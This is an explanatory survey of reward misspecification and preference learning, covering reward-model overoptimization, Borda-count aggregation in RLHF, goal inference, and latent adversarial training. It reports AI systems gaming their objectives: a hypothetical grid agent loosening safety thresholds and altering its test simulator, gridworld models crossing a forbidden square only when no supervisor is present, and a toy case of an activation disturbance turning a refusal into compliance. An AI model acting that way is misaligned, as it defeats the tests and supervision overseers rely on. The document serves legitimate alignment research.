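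Their example of a catastrophe involves two kinds of failure. A coding agent for an electricity grid is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Loosening the thresholds trades a safety margin that the reward doesn't mention for fewer outages, much as the 2020 model predicts. Altering the simulator makes the test scores meaningless without taking a resource from anything, so it isn't that kind of trade-off.

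Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent is limited enough. The limited agent maximizes expected proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the best uninformed behaviour. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy of that size, combined with some penalty strength, leads the agent to do better on average than the best uninformed behaviour. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires only that some policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ, so that a little information helps the agent choose between them.

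The law doesn't give the right penalty for an existing proxy, and the improvement could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues prove theorems only for fixed proxies, but they also see promise in updating the proxy while the agent works, which is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy.

### The rise and fall of reward in language models

In language models, researchers have measured the point at which further optimization starts to do harm. Doing this for RLHF with human judges would take an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a learned reward function, or reward model, with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of those labels.

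The researchers optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the distance from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the probabilities of different answers move away from their original values. With $d$ as its square root, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

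$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises and $\beta$ how strongly it bends downwards. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, which takes about 150 answers, and returns to its starting level at $d = 4$, which takes about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

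They noticed that their curves closely resembled those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy examples, but they attributed the fall mainly to the reward model failing on unfamiliar answers. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to favour length, and optimization produces answers far longer than any in that data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same explanation.

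Random error that follows a bell curve can't account for the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise, and the gold score follows a bell curve with the same variance, then the average gold score rises half as much as the proxy and never drops. Gao and colleagues leave open whether noise with some other distribution contributes to the fall.

The failure on unfamiliar answers doesn't require a shared resource, since the proxy can overvalue length even if added length doesn't reduce accuracy. Gao and colleagues add that the failure resembles that of a proxy that ignores relevant features, and the curves can't fully distinguish the two. But the gold model's labels reflected everything it valued, so the comparisons omitted no relevant attribute. Larger proxies trained on the same number of comparisons also had a smaller $\beta$, which suggests that the small proxies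 had learned the gold model's preferences badly.

A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

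They also used the formula to predict the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, covering the same distance in $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This broadly matches the flattening that Wolf and colleagues later found after three rounds.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. Correcting for length didn't eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

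Aouad and colleagues asked how far developers should optimize, given the number of comparisons $M$ behind the proxy. (They are at MIT, but the paper doesn't connect them with the Algorithmic Alignment Group.) In their theory, the gain in true reward grows no faster than the square root of $\log M$ or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. The limit exists because $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many random answers improves very slowly as their number rises.

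They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the square root of $M$ explained only 80.3%. If the peak is proportional to the square root of $\log M$, 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40%. The theory explains the height of the peak better than the fall after it, because the proxy they construct is right on average given the data, so optimizing it further never does harm.

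### How a rare error takes over

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show how the damage from an error in the proxy grows as a model moves away from its starting point. They consider training that maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\lambda}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the proxy scores an answer too highly, that answer's probability is multiplied by an extra $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$ before rescaling, and halving $\lambda$ squares this factor.

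Suppose 90% of a model's answers are ordinary, with a true reward of 0, and 9% are good, with a true reward of 1. The proxy scores both kinds correctly. The remaining 1% are misleading answers with a true reward of −1, but the proxy scores them 2.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Good answers | Misleading answers | True reward, trained on the proxy | True reward, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
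| No training | 9% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 26% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 84% | −0.70 | 0.85 |

In the example, the true reward rises and then collapses, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although nothing competes for a resource. When the penalty is strong, the good answers gain more because they are more common to begin with. As the penalty weakens, the misleading answers' higher score outweighs their rarity.

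Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact expression for the true reward lost by training on the proxy, and also a simpler bound for rewards that can't be arbitrarily large:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}}[r^*]\,\right| \;\leq\; C_\lambda \; \text{sd}(r^*)\, \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[(\tilde{r} - r^*)^2\big]}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the model trained on the true reward $r^*$, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the one trained on the proxy $\tilde{r}$. The standard deviation $\text{sd}(r^*)$ and the average error are both computed over the original model's answers. In the example, the square root on the right is only 0.3, because the original model rarely gives misleading answers. For the bound to hold, $C_\lambda$ must be at least 0.8 when $\lambda = 1$ and about 17 when $\lambda = 0.25$. A developer who tested the proxy only on the original model's answers would therefore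 get little warning.

One remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the lost reward then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, provided that the models' errors average out to zero. Errors don't average out if every model omits the same thing. The researchers leave such systematic biases to future work, so their guarantee doesn't cover the incomplete proxies of the 2020 paper.

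### Correcting one flaw can expose another

Developers often respond to a known flaw by penalizing it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a common example, a penalty on long answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an existing reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and repeated each setting four times.

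| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length of the answers would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which indicates that the penalty caused the damage. Flattery didn't change significantly.

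Of these language-model experiments, this one is probably closest to the resource trade-off. The largest penalty subtracts 0.08 points per token, and the model may save tokens by dropping words that would have helped it answer correctly. Lamparth and colleagues instead argue that the penalty discourages hedging and that reward models treat unhedged answers as confident ones, so optimization shifts from length to confidence. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

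They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. The proof uses four cases that differ only in the model at the start of training. The corrected reward and its test results are the same in all four, but training leads to four different outcomes. To tell these outcomes apart, developers need to compare answers from models trained with and without the correction, and to track features that the correction didn't target. Even this fuller test covers only the features someone chooses to track. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to establish success.

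### Gridworlds in text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid puzzles, for language models. In some puzzles, the model receives an observed reward while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. The researchers trained Qwen models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four puzzles, two of which had a hidden score.

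In one of these two, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square, and taking it loses the model points only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. In two of three runs of the model with 7 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 25 and the hidden score about 10. With 14 billion parameters, the figures were about 40 and 25. By these rounded figures, the gap is about 15 points for both models, though Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrower for the larger one.

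This resembles the robot and the vase, since avoiding the square takes extra steps and the reward omits the harm. But the result isn't the decline that Theorem 2 describes, because models of all four sizes scored near the bottom before training. A hidden score of 25 is therefore a large improvement, though still below the maximum of about 40.

The other puzzle is a boat race that rewards crossing arrows in the right direction. Models of every size learned to move back and forth over one arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, they earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure to explore, because the models quickly found a strategy that earned reward and never tried completing a lap. On the shortcut puzzle, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the same result.

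Other tests suggest that the reward was also part of the problem. Without any training on the puzzles, the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, earning an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Going round the track thus earned hardly more observed reward than looping over one arrow, so training would have done little to make a model that discovered laps switch to them.

Some good scores were accidental. Qwen3-235B-Thinking also did well on a puzzle about accepting interruption, because it mistook the square that could shut it down for an object to collect. In the puzzle closest to the vase problem, a model has to push a box without trapping it against a wall. Çağatan and Zhao tested this puzzle only on models that hadn't trained on the puzzles. The hidden scores were 6 to 10 points below the observed rewards, which they don't consider a large gap. Nobody has yet used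 this version to test whether training makes such side effects worse.

### Testing on requirements the system hasn't seen

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose testing a system on held-out proxies, much as researchers already test on held-out data. The designer writes many specific requirements instead of a single objective. Each requirement has its own measure of failure, range of situations and threshold for acceptable performance. A self-driving car might have one requirement for imitating human drivers on ordinary roads and another for avoiding rare hazards. The system trains on some of the requirements, and the designer checks whether it also satisfies the others.

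The thresholds limit optimization, because the system gains nothing by exceeding a requirement. Suppose the recommendation site starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ again. If the requirements are 5 for revenue and 5 for engagement quality, an efficient system can stop once it reaches those levels. Even if it takes everything it needs from well-being, the site ends at $(5, 5, 7, 1)$, with a true utility of 18. Maximizing the same two attributes without a threshold would have left the site with a true utility of 14.1.

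Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing is enough. They score a violation as the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds its threshold, with all losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. Their simpler method takes 3,506 new requirements, with ten examples of each, to estimate the gap between training requirements and new ones to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A system that met its training requirements but completely failed one in ten new requirements would have a gap of at most 0.1, so even this much testing might not reveal the problem.

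The guarantee also applies only to requirements drawn from the same source as the held-out ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture what people want is still an open problem. If nobody on the recommendation site's team thinks to write a requirement about well-being, the held-out set won't contain one either, and the site can pass every test at $(5, 5, 7, 1)$.

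## From written rewards to learned preferences in language models

People often notice flaws they would never have thought to write a rule against. Developers of language models therefore learn rewards from people's choices, and the MIT group has studied what these learned rewards leave out.

### How the group's agenda changed

The Algorithmic Alignment Group's publication list has 31 papers from 2022 to 2025. Judging by their titles, none is about inferring a true reward from a written one. At least a dozen are about attacking, defending or interpreting trained models, including two 2024 papers on latent adversarial training. In 2023 the group published a survey of the limits of RLHF. Four of the eight papers from 2025 are about governance or misuse.

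Hadfield-Menell has presented some of the newer work as a response to the older results. In December 2023 he gave a talk on incomplete objectives, announced by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. According to the abstract, he began with the result that optimizing incomplete goals reliably leads to unhelpful or harmful actions, then discussed remedies: building human feedback into objectives, interpreting what systems have learned, and keeping them uncertain about the intended goal.

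An earlier Tech Policy Press profile, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, describes Hadfield-Menell's subject as "agent alignment" and gives human–robot teams as an example. On his current website, he says the group works on interpreting and evaluating the internals of AI systems, learning from human feedback, and designing the social structures needed to oversee AI.

None of these descriptions explains the change. The most likely reason is that language models became the systems people most wanted to align, and nobody writes a language model's rewards by hand the way Alice wrote hers. The group's membership probably mattered too, since one researcher, Stephen Casper, is an author of 20 of the 31 papers.

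### Turning choices into a reward

In RLHF, people choose between pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model to those choices, then train the language model further to score well on that reward. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) still calls it the standard method for aligning language models with human preferences.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that someone chooses output $a$ over output $b$:

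$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

If 80% of people choose $a$ over $b$, the formula fits when $a$'s reward is 1.39 higher than $b$'s, because $e^{1.39}$ is about 4, the ratio of 80% to 20%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing. The program searches for the rewards that make all the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The formula closely resembles the observation model in inverse reward design (IRD), since in both the odds of an option grow exponentially with its reward. But IRD keeps a posterior over many possible rewards, while ordinary RLHF keeps only the best fit. A reward model therefore gives a definite score to every answer, even one unlike any that people compared.

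A choice also doesn't show why someone made it. Hahm and colleagues consider a model whose better answers tend to promote a certain brand. People choose those answers for their quality, but the reward model learns to reward promoting the brand as well, and RLHF then makes the promotion more common.

### What a single reward computes when people differ

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be who made the choice, which instructions they were following, or a mistake they made. (The first two authors were at Berkeley.)

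Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most students benefit slightly, while those who need the grant lose a great deal.

For example, suppose 80% of students are high-income and the chatbot can give three answers. Each student always chooses the answer worth more to them.

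| Answer | Value to high-income students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Average win rate | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 2.6 |
| Deadlines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.7 |
| Pell Grant | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 |

The grant information has the highest average value but the lowest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward always ranks answers by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Under that rule, each voter ranks the options and gives 0 points to the last, 1 to the next and so on. With 100 students, essay advice gets 180 points, deadlines 80 and the grant information 40. Dividing these scores by the maximum of 200 gives the win rates in the table.

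The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the win rate the formula predicts for each answer, averaged over its opponents, equals the actual one. In the example, the formula predicts that essay advice beats deadlines 87% of the time and the grant 93%, which averages to the observed 90%. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted average, so it also has a higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

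More data wouldn't help the low-income students. If they valued the grant information at 3 instead of 20, its average value would fall from 4 to 0.6, below both other answers, but every student would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

The two rankings do agree if hidden context acts like the same random noise on every answer. Borda counting also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. This hurts the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

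Borda counting can also reward people for lying about their preferences. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, A, C. A's average win rate is 80% and B's is 70%, so A comes first. If the 40% pretend to prefer C to A, A's win rate drops to 60% while B's stays at 70%, so B comes first.

### Learning a range of scores

Distributional preference learning (DPL) gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and the probability of a choice becomes

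$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $x$. A second version spreads probability over a fixed set of scores.

This range represents variation caused by hidden context, so it can stay wide no matter how many comparisons people make, whereas good evidence narrows the posterior in IRD.

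Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on a public dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful and honest of two answers and others chose the more harmless one. The reward models weren't given the instruction behind each choice in the combined data. The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, to measure how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often each model picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

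| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, bell curve | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, bell curve, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, fixed scores | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
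| DPL, fixed scores, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rank each answer by the 1st percentile of its range of scores, much as the IRD robot planned for the worst case. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because people disagree about it, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer's 1st percentile is −2.5 and the refusal's is −0.7, so the cautious version ranks the refusal higher despite its lower mean.

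Without caution, DPL did worse than the ordinary reward model. Cautious DPL reduced the harmful preferences by up to almost half, but it also lowered helpfulness by about two points. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them.

DPL also detected the mixture of instructions. In the bell-curve version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that something important is missing from the data.

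But caution would make things worse for the students who need the Pell Grant. The grant information is worth nothing to most students, so the 1st percentile of its value is 0, compared with 2 for essay advice and 1 for deadlines. The cautious chatbot would not mention the grant, just as the robot in Lavaland walked around the gold. DPL can show that people disagree about an answer, but a developer still has to find out why and decide what to do. The estimated range depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when it is accurate.

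The group has since applied a similar idea to mathematics, where people can check the answers. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, study reward models that score each step of a solution. Developers use these scores as the probability $p$ that the language model will reach the right answer, and they are often too optimistic. This matters when a system decides how many solutions to try. To have a probability $C$ of at least one correct solution, it needs

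$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts, rounded up. For a 99% chance, that is 7 attempts if $p$ is 0.5. If $p$ is really 0.2, seven attempts give only a 79% chance, and the system needs 21.

The method predicts a full distribution for $p$, so the system can plan with a cautious estimate. It made the probabilities substantially more accurate for reward models that already ranked solutions well, and it generally led to more correct final answers than the uncorrected scores did.

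### Why training reduces variety

The Borda result concerns the reward model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, looked at the next step, where the language model trains against that reward. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. Slocum and colleagues prove that if a share $p$ of people prefer answer $y$ to the only alternative, the ideal result is

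$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

Developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds that people prefer one answer over another to the 10th power or higher. Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two answers, and the original model gave both equally often. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to one, so the minority's answer almost disappears. If the majority is only 55%, the model still gives its preferred answer 88% of the time.

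This also happens to harmless variation. If people slightly prefer one of two synonyms, a trained model may use it nearly every time. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member, it repeatedly gave the doctor the same name and used the same family relationship.

They attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. This is true only in a limited sense, because without any penalty the model would give the majority's answer every time. The penalty both rewards variety and discourages answers that the original model rarely gave, and a single setting, $\beta$, controls the strength of both effects. Raising $\beta$ restores variety but also keeps the model close to the original.

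Their method, soft preference learning, splits the penalty in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures the variety of the model's answers, and the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when those answers would have been unlikely from the original model. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives back the usual method. The ideal result for two answers is now

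$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

The advantage is clearest when the original model disagrees with the public. The table shows how often the trained model gives the answer that 80% of people prefer:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Original model gave it 50% of the time | Original model gave it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 31% |
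| 1 | 0.1 | 80% | 76% |

A single setting forces the developer to choose between erasing the minority's answer and deferring to the original model, but using two keeps the result close to what people prefer.

Developers can already get variety more simply by raising the temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the possible next words at every step. This quickly leads to nonsense because each step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose a higher temperature raises the chance of a bad word from 0.1% to 1%. In a 200-word answer, the chance of at least one bad word rises from 18% to 87%. Soft preference learning instead evens out the probabilities of whole answers, so the most popular answer stays the most likely and answers that contain nonsense stay rare.

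Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on comparisons and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared their method, soft preference learning, with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO at higher temperatures in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure. In six of them, it also beat three other techniques for sampling varied answers.

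Variety also helped on hard mathematics problems, where a model that always tries the same approach keeps failing. On the hardest grade-school problems, the new method needed 84 attempts to match DPO's results with 128. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works. On multiple-choice questions, the new method's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

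In theory, setting $\alpha$ to 1 makes the model represent people's preferences in proportion, apart from the influence of the original model. But quality fell at high values of $\alpha$, and intermediate values gave the best results. This may be partly because people make mistakes. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one of the datasets, probably often by accident, and a model that reproduces those disagreements also reproduces the errors. Favouring the majority then helps, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

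Proportional answers can also be unsuitable. A college chatbot that chose between essay advice and Pell Grant information in exact proportion to its users' preferences would give the grant information to one student in five, picked at random, and most of the students who needed it wouldn't get it.

### Keeping uncertainty about goals in ordinary language

A chatbot could find out which students need the grant by talking to them. Language can convey far more than a choice between two answers, though it still needs interpretation. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), treats speaking as a kind of reward design, in which people choose words to lead the listener to behave well. In the paper's simulations, speakers tended to give instructions when they thought only about the present situation, and to describe what they valued when they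 thought about unknown future situations.

In the earlier example, Alice might say "turn left" if she had one map in mind, and "avoid grass" if she expected the robot to encounter many maps. A listener who took "turn left" as a general rule would misunderstand her. The listener that Sumers and colleagues propose infers both what the speaker values and how far ahead she was thinking. This approach applies IRD's principle that a designer's words are evidence about the situations she had in mind.

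In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that keeps a list of possible goals in plain English and a probability for each. After every reply from the user, it prompts a language model to play a person with each goal and calculates how likely that person would be to give the same reply. Suppose "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles" start out equally likely, and the user says "I'd like something sweet." If the model would say this 2% of the time when playing someone who wants cocoa and 0.1% of the time when playing someone who wants noodles, the probability of cocoa rises to 95%.

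The assistant also needs a way to detect when the right goal isn't on its list. Ma and colleagues add an "unspecified goal", for which the model plays a person with no particular goal. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing", the unspecified goal may predict those words better than either cocoa or noodles. If so, the assistant prompts a language model to propose new goals.

This avoids the normalizing constant that made IRD take so much computation, because a language model's probabilities for everything a person might say already add up to one.

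IRD derived its probabilities from how each proxy would work in a known environment, but a language model's come from patterns in text. The assistant therefore has no record of which problems the user has considered.

The inference worked well when tested on its own. Given 20 candidate goals, the smaller of two language models picked a correct goal 94.4% of the time, and the larger model did so 88.3% of the time. The test was fairly easy, though, because the assistant only had to match a sentence with a rephrasing of it.

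In simulated grocery shopping and household tasks, human evaluators preferred the full system to one that asked a language model for the most likely goal without calculating probabilities. They did not significantly prefer it to a system that did not track goals and just read the whole conversation. A language model played the user in every conversation.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, connected this approach to the assistance games that Hadfield-Menell had developed at Berkeley. They write that researchers hadn't applied assistance games to language-model agents because the games assume fixed preferences from a known set, while people form and revise their goals during a conversation. A user might start with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for 12 people, then add that it can't contain dairy.

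Their open-universe assistance game (the paper's original title was *Open-Universe Assistance Games*) therefore replaces the fixed parameter $\theta$ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. The reward is the number of current goals that the agent has satisfied. This reward makes the game simple to state but counts every goal equally. A cart that ignores a dairy allergy scores the same as one that ignores a favourite brand of flour, unless the goals or the reward also include each goal's importance.

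Exact inference in this game is impossible in practice, so the agent again uses language models to propose, rank and remove goals. In one version, a model judges which of two sets of goals is more likely given the conversation, and the agent keeps score as in a tournament. A set with 6 points for wins and 2 for losses has an estimated win rate of 75%. The agent acts on sets with a high win rate and little uncertainty about that rate. This is further from Bayesian inference than the 2024 method, because a 75% win rate against other candidates doesn't mean a 75% chance of being right.

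On 30 multiple-choice questions, the tournament picked a correct goal every time when the list of candidates included one, while asking a model directly succeeded 56–63% of the time. When the system had to generate the list itself, the tournament's accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as every other method. The hard part is therefore coming up with the right goal. IRD had the same weakness, because it could not find a true reward that its prior excluded.

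Ma and colleagues then tested complete agents on grocery shopping, household tasks and programming. In every setting, at least one version of their method matched or beat agents that relied on the conversation or a summary of it, though it cost somewhat more to run. This is only modest evidence for the method because the best version varied. The method also scored much higher on interpretability, but the scoring explicitly penalized agents that didn't display their goals. One benefit of the written list is that a user could correct a mistake in it before the agent acted on it, but Ma and colleagues leave this to future studies.

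In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty about the reward gave it a provable reason to defer to the human. The new agent passes the goals it is unsure about to a language model, which can decide to ask the user about them. Ma and colleagues don't claim that these decisions are optimal, so they have no comparable proof that the agent will ask when it should or accept being switched off.

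## Adversarial training against failures nobody listed

Asking the user can clear up a misunderstanding about her goals, but a language model can also misbehave in ways that neither she nor its developer anticipated. Developers usually respond with adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. This fixes the failures they find but often does little to prevent others. A list of failures, like a written reward, has gaps because nobody can foresee every situation.

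### Deciding what counts as a bad output

An automated search for failures needs a way to recognize them. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, point out that earlier searches mostly relied on an existing classifier or a list of forbidden phrases. Such a search adds little, because developers who can already detect bad outputs automatically could filter them out. The paper proposes that testers first look at a wide range of a model's outputs and then establish a measure of failure based on what they see.

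The researchers tried this with GPT-3, looking for statements that a typical person would know to be false, such as "The child of identical twins is also a twin." They asked the model for interesting facts, collected 20,000 statements, and had two people label each one. After reading some of the output, they added a third label, "neither", for opinions, vague claims and obscure facts. For example, "Rainforests are amazing places" is neither true nor false by common knowledge.

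Of the statements, 60% were labelled true, 22% false and 18% neither. The two labellers agreed on 60.5% of them. On 27.7%, only one labeller chose "neither", and on 11.7% one chose "true" and the other "false". The labels also follow common belief, which isn't always correct. For example, labellers marked the claim that camels store water in their humps as true, and the claim that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived as neither.

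The third label mattered. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on an existing dataset with only true and false claims, and it classified 61% of GPT-3's statements as false. When they searched for text that this classifier would label false, they got violent or nonsensical text that made no claim. With the three-label classifier, they instead found political statements that resembled misinformation. A classifier trained on labels from ChatGPT rather than people was also easy to fool.

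This is reward hacking again, with the measure of failure as the proxy. Casper and colleagues call the mistake "choice set misspecification", a term from research on inferring rewards, because two labels don't let a person describe a statement that fits neither. Their own classifier was also rough, correctly labelling 90% of the true statements it hadn't seen, 44% of the false ones and 19% of the rest.

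### Disturbing the model from the inside

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is meant to work without examples of the failure. Researchers had previously used it mainly to make image classifiers more robust to small input changes. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) asked whether it could also protect models from failures that their developers don't know about.

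A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Activations represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than the input does. A secret phrase that makes a model misbehave could be almost impossible to find among all possible texts. The researchers hypothesize that it is easier to reach the internal state behind the misbehaviour by changing the activations directly.

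Training repeats four steps:

1. Run an example $x$ through the first few layers, $f$, to get its activations.
2. Add a disturbance $\delta$, run the remaining layers, $g$, and measure the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is how far the output is from the desired output $y$.
3. Change $\delta$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, shrink it if it exceeds a size limit $\epsilon$, and repeat this search several times.
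4. Keep the disturbance in place and adjust the model's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss.

As a formula, this is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \leq \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

The maximum is the search for the worst disturbance, and the minimum is the training step. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same formula but adds $\delta_i$ to the input $x_i$.

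Suppose a model has only two activations, $a$ and $b$, and refuses a dangerous request whenever $3a + 4b - 5$ is positive. The request sets both to 1, so the score is 2 and the model refuses. If a disturbance to the activations can have a size of at most 0.5, the worst one lowers $a$ by 0.3 and $b$ by 0.4, so the score falls to −0.5 and the model complies. Training then changes the weights until the model refuses even with the disturbance. A random disturbance of the same size usually does less harm, and with thousands of activations it would do almost none, because it would hardly ever point in a damaging direction.

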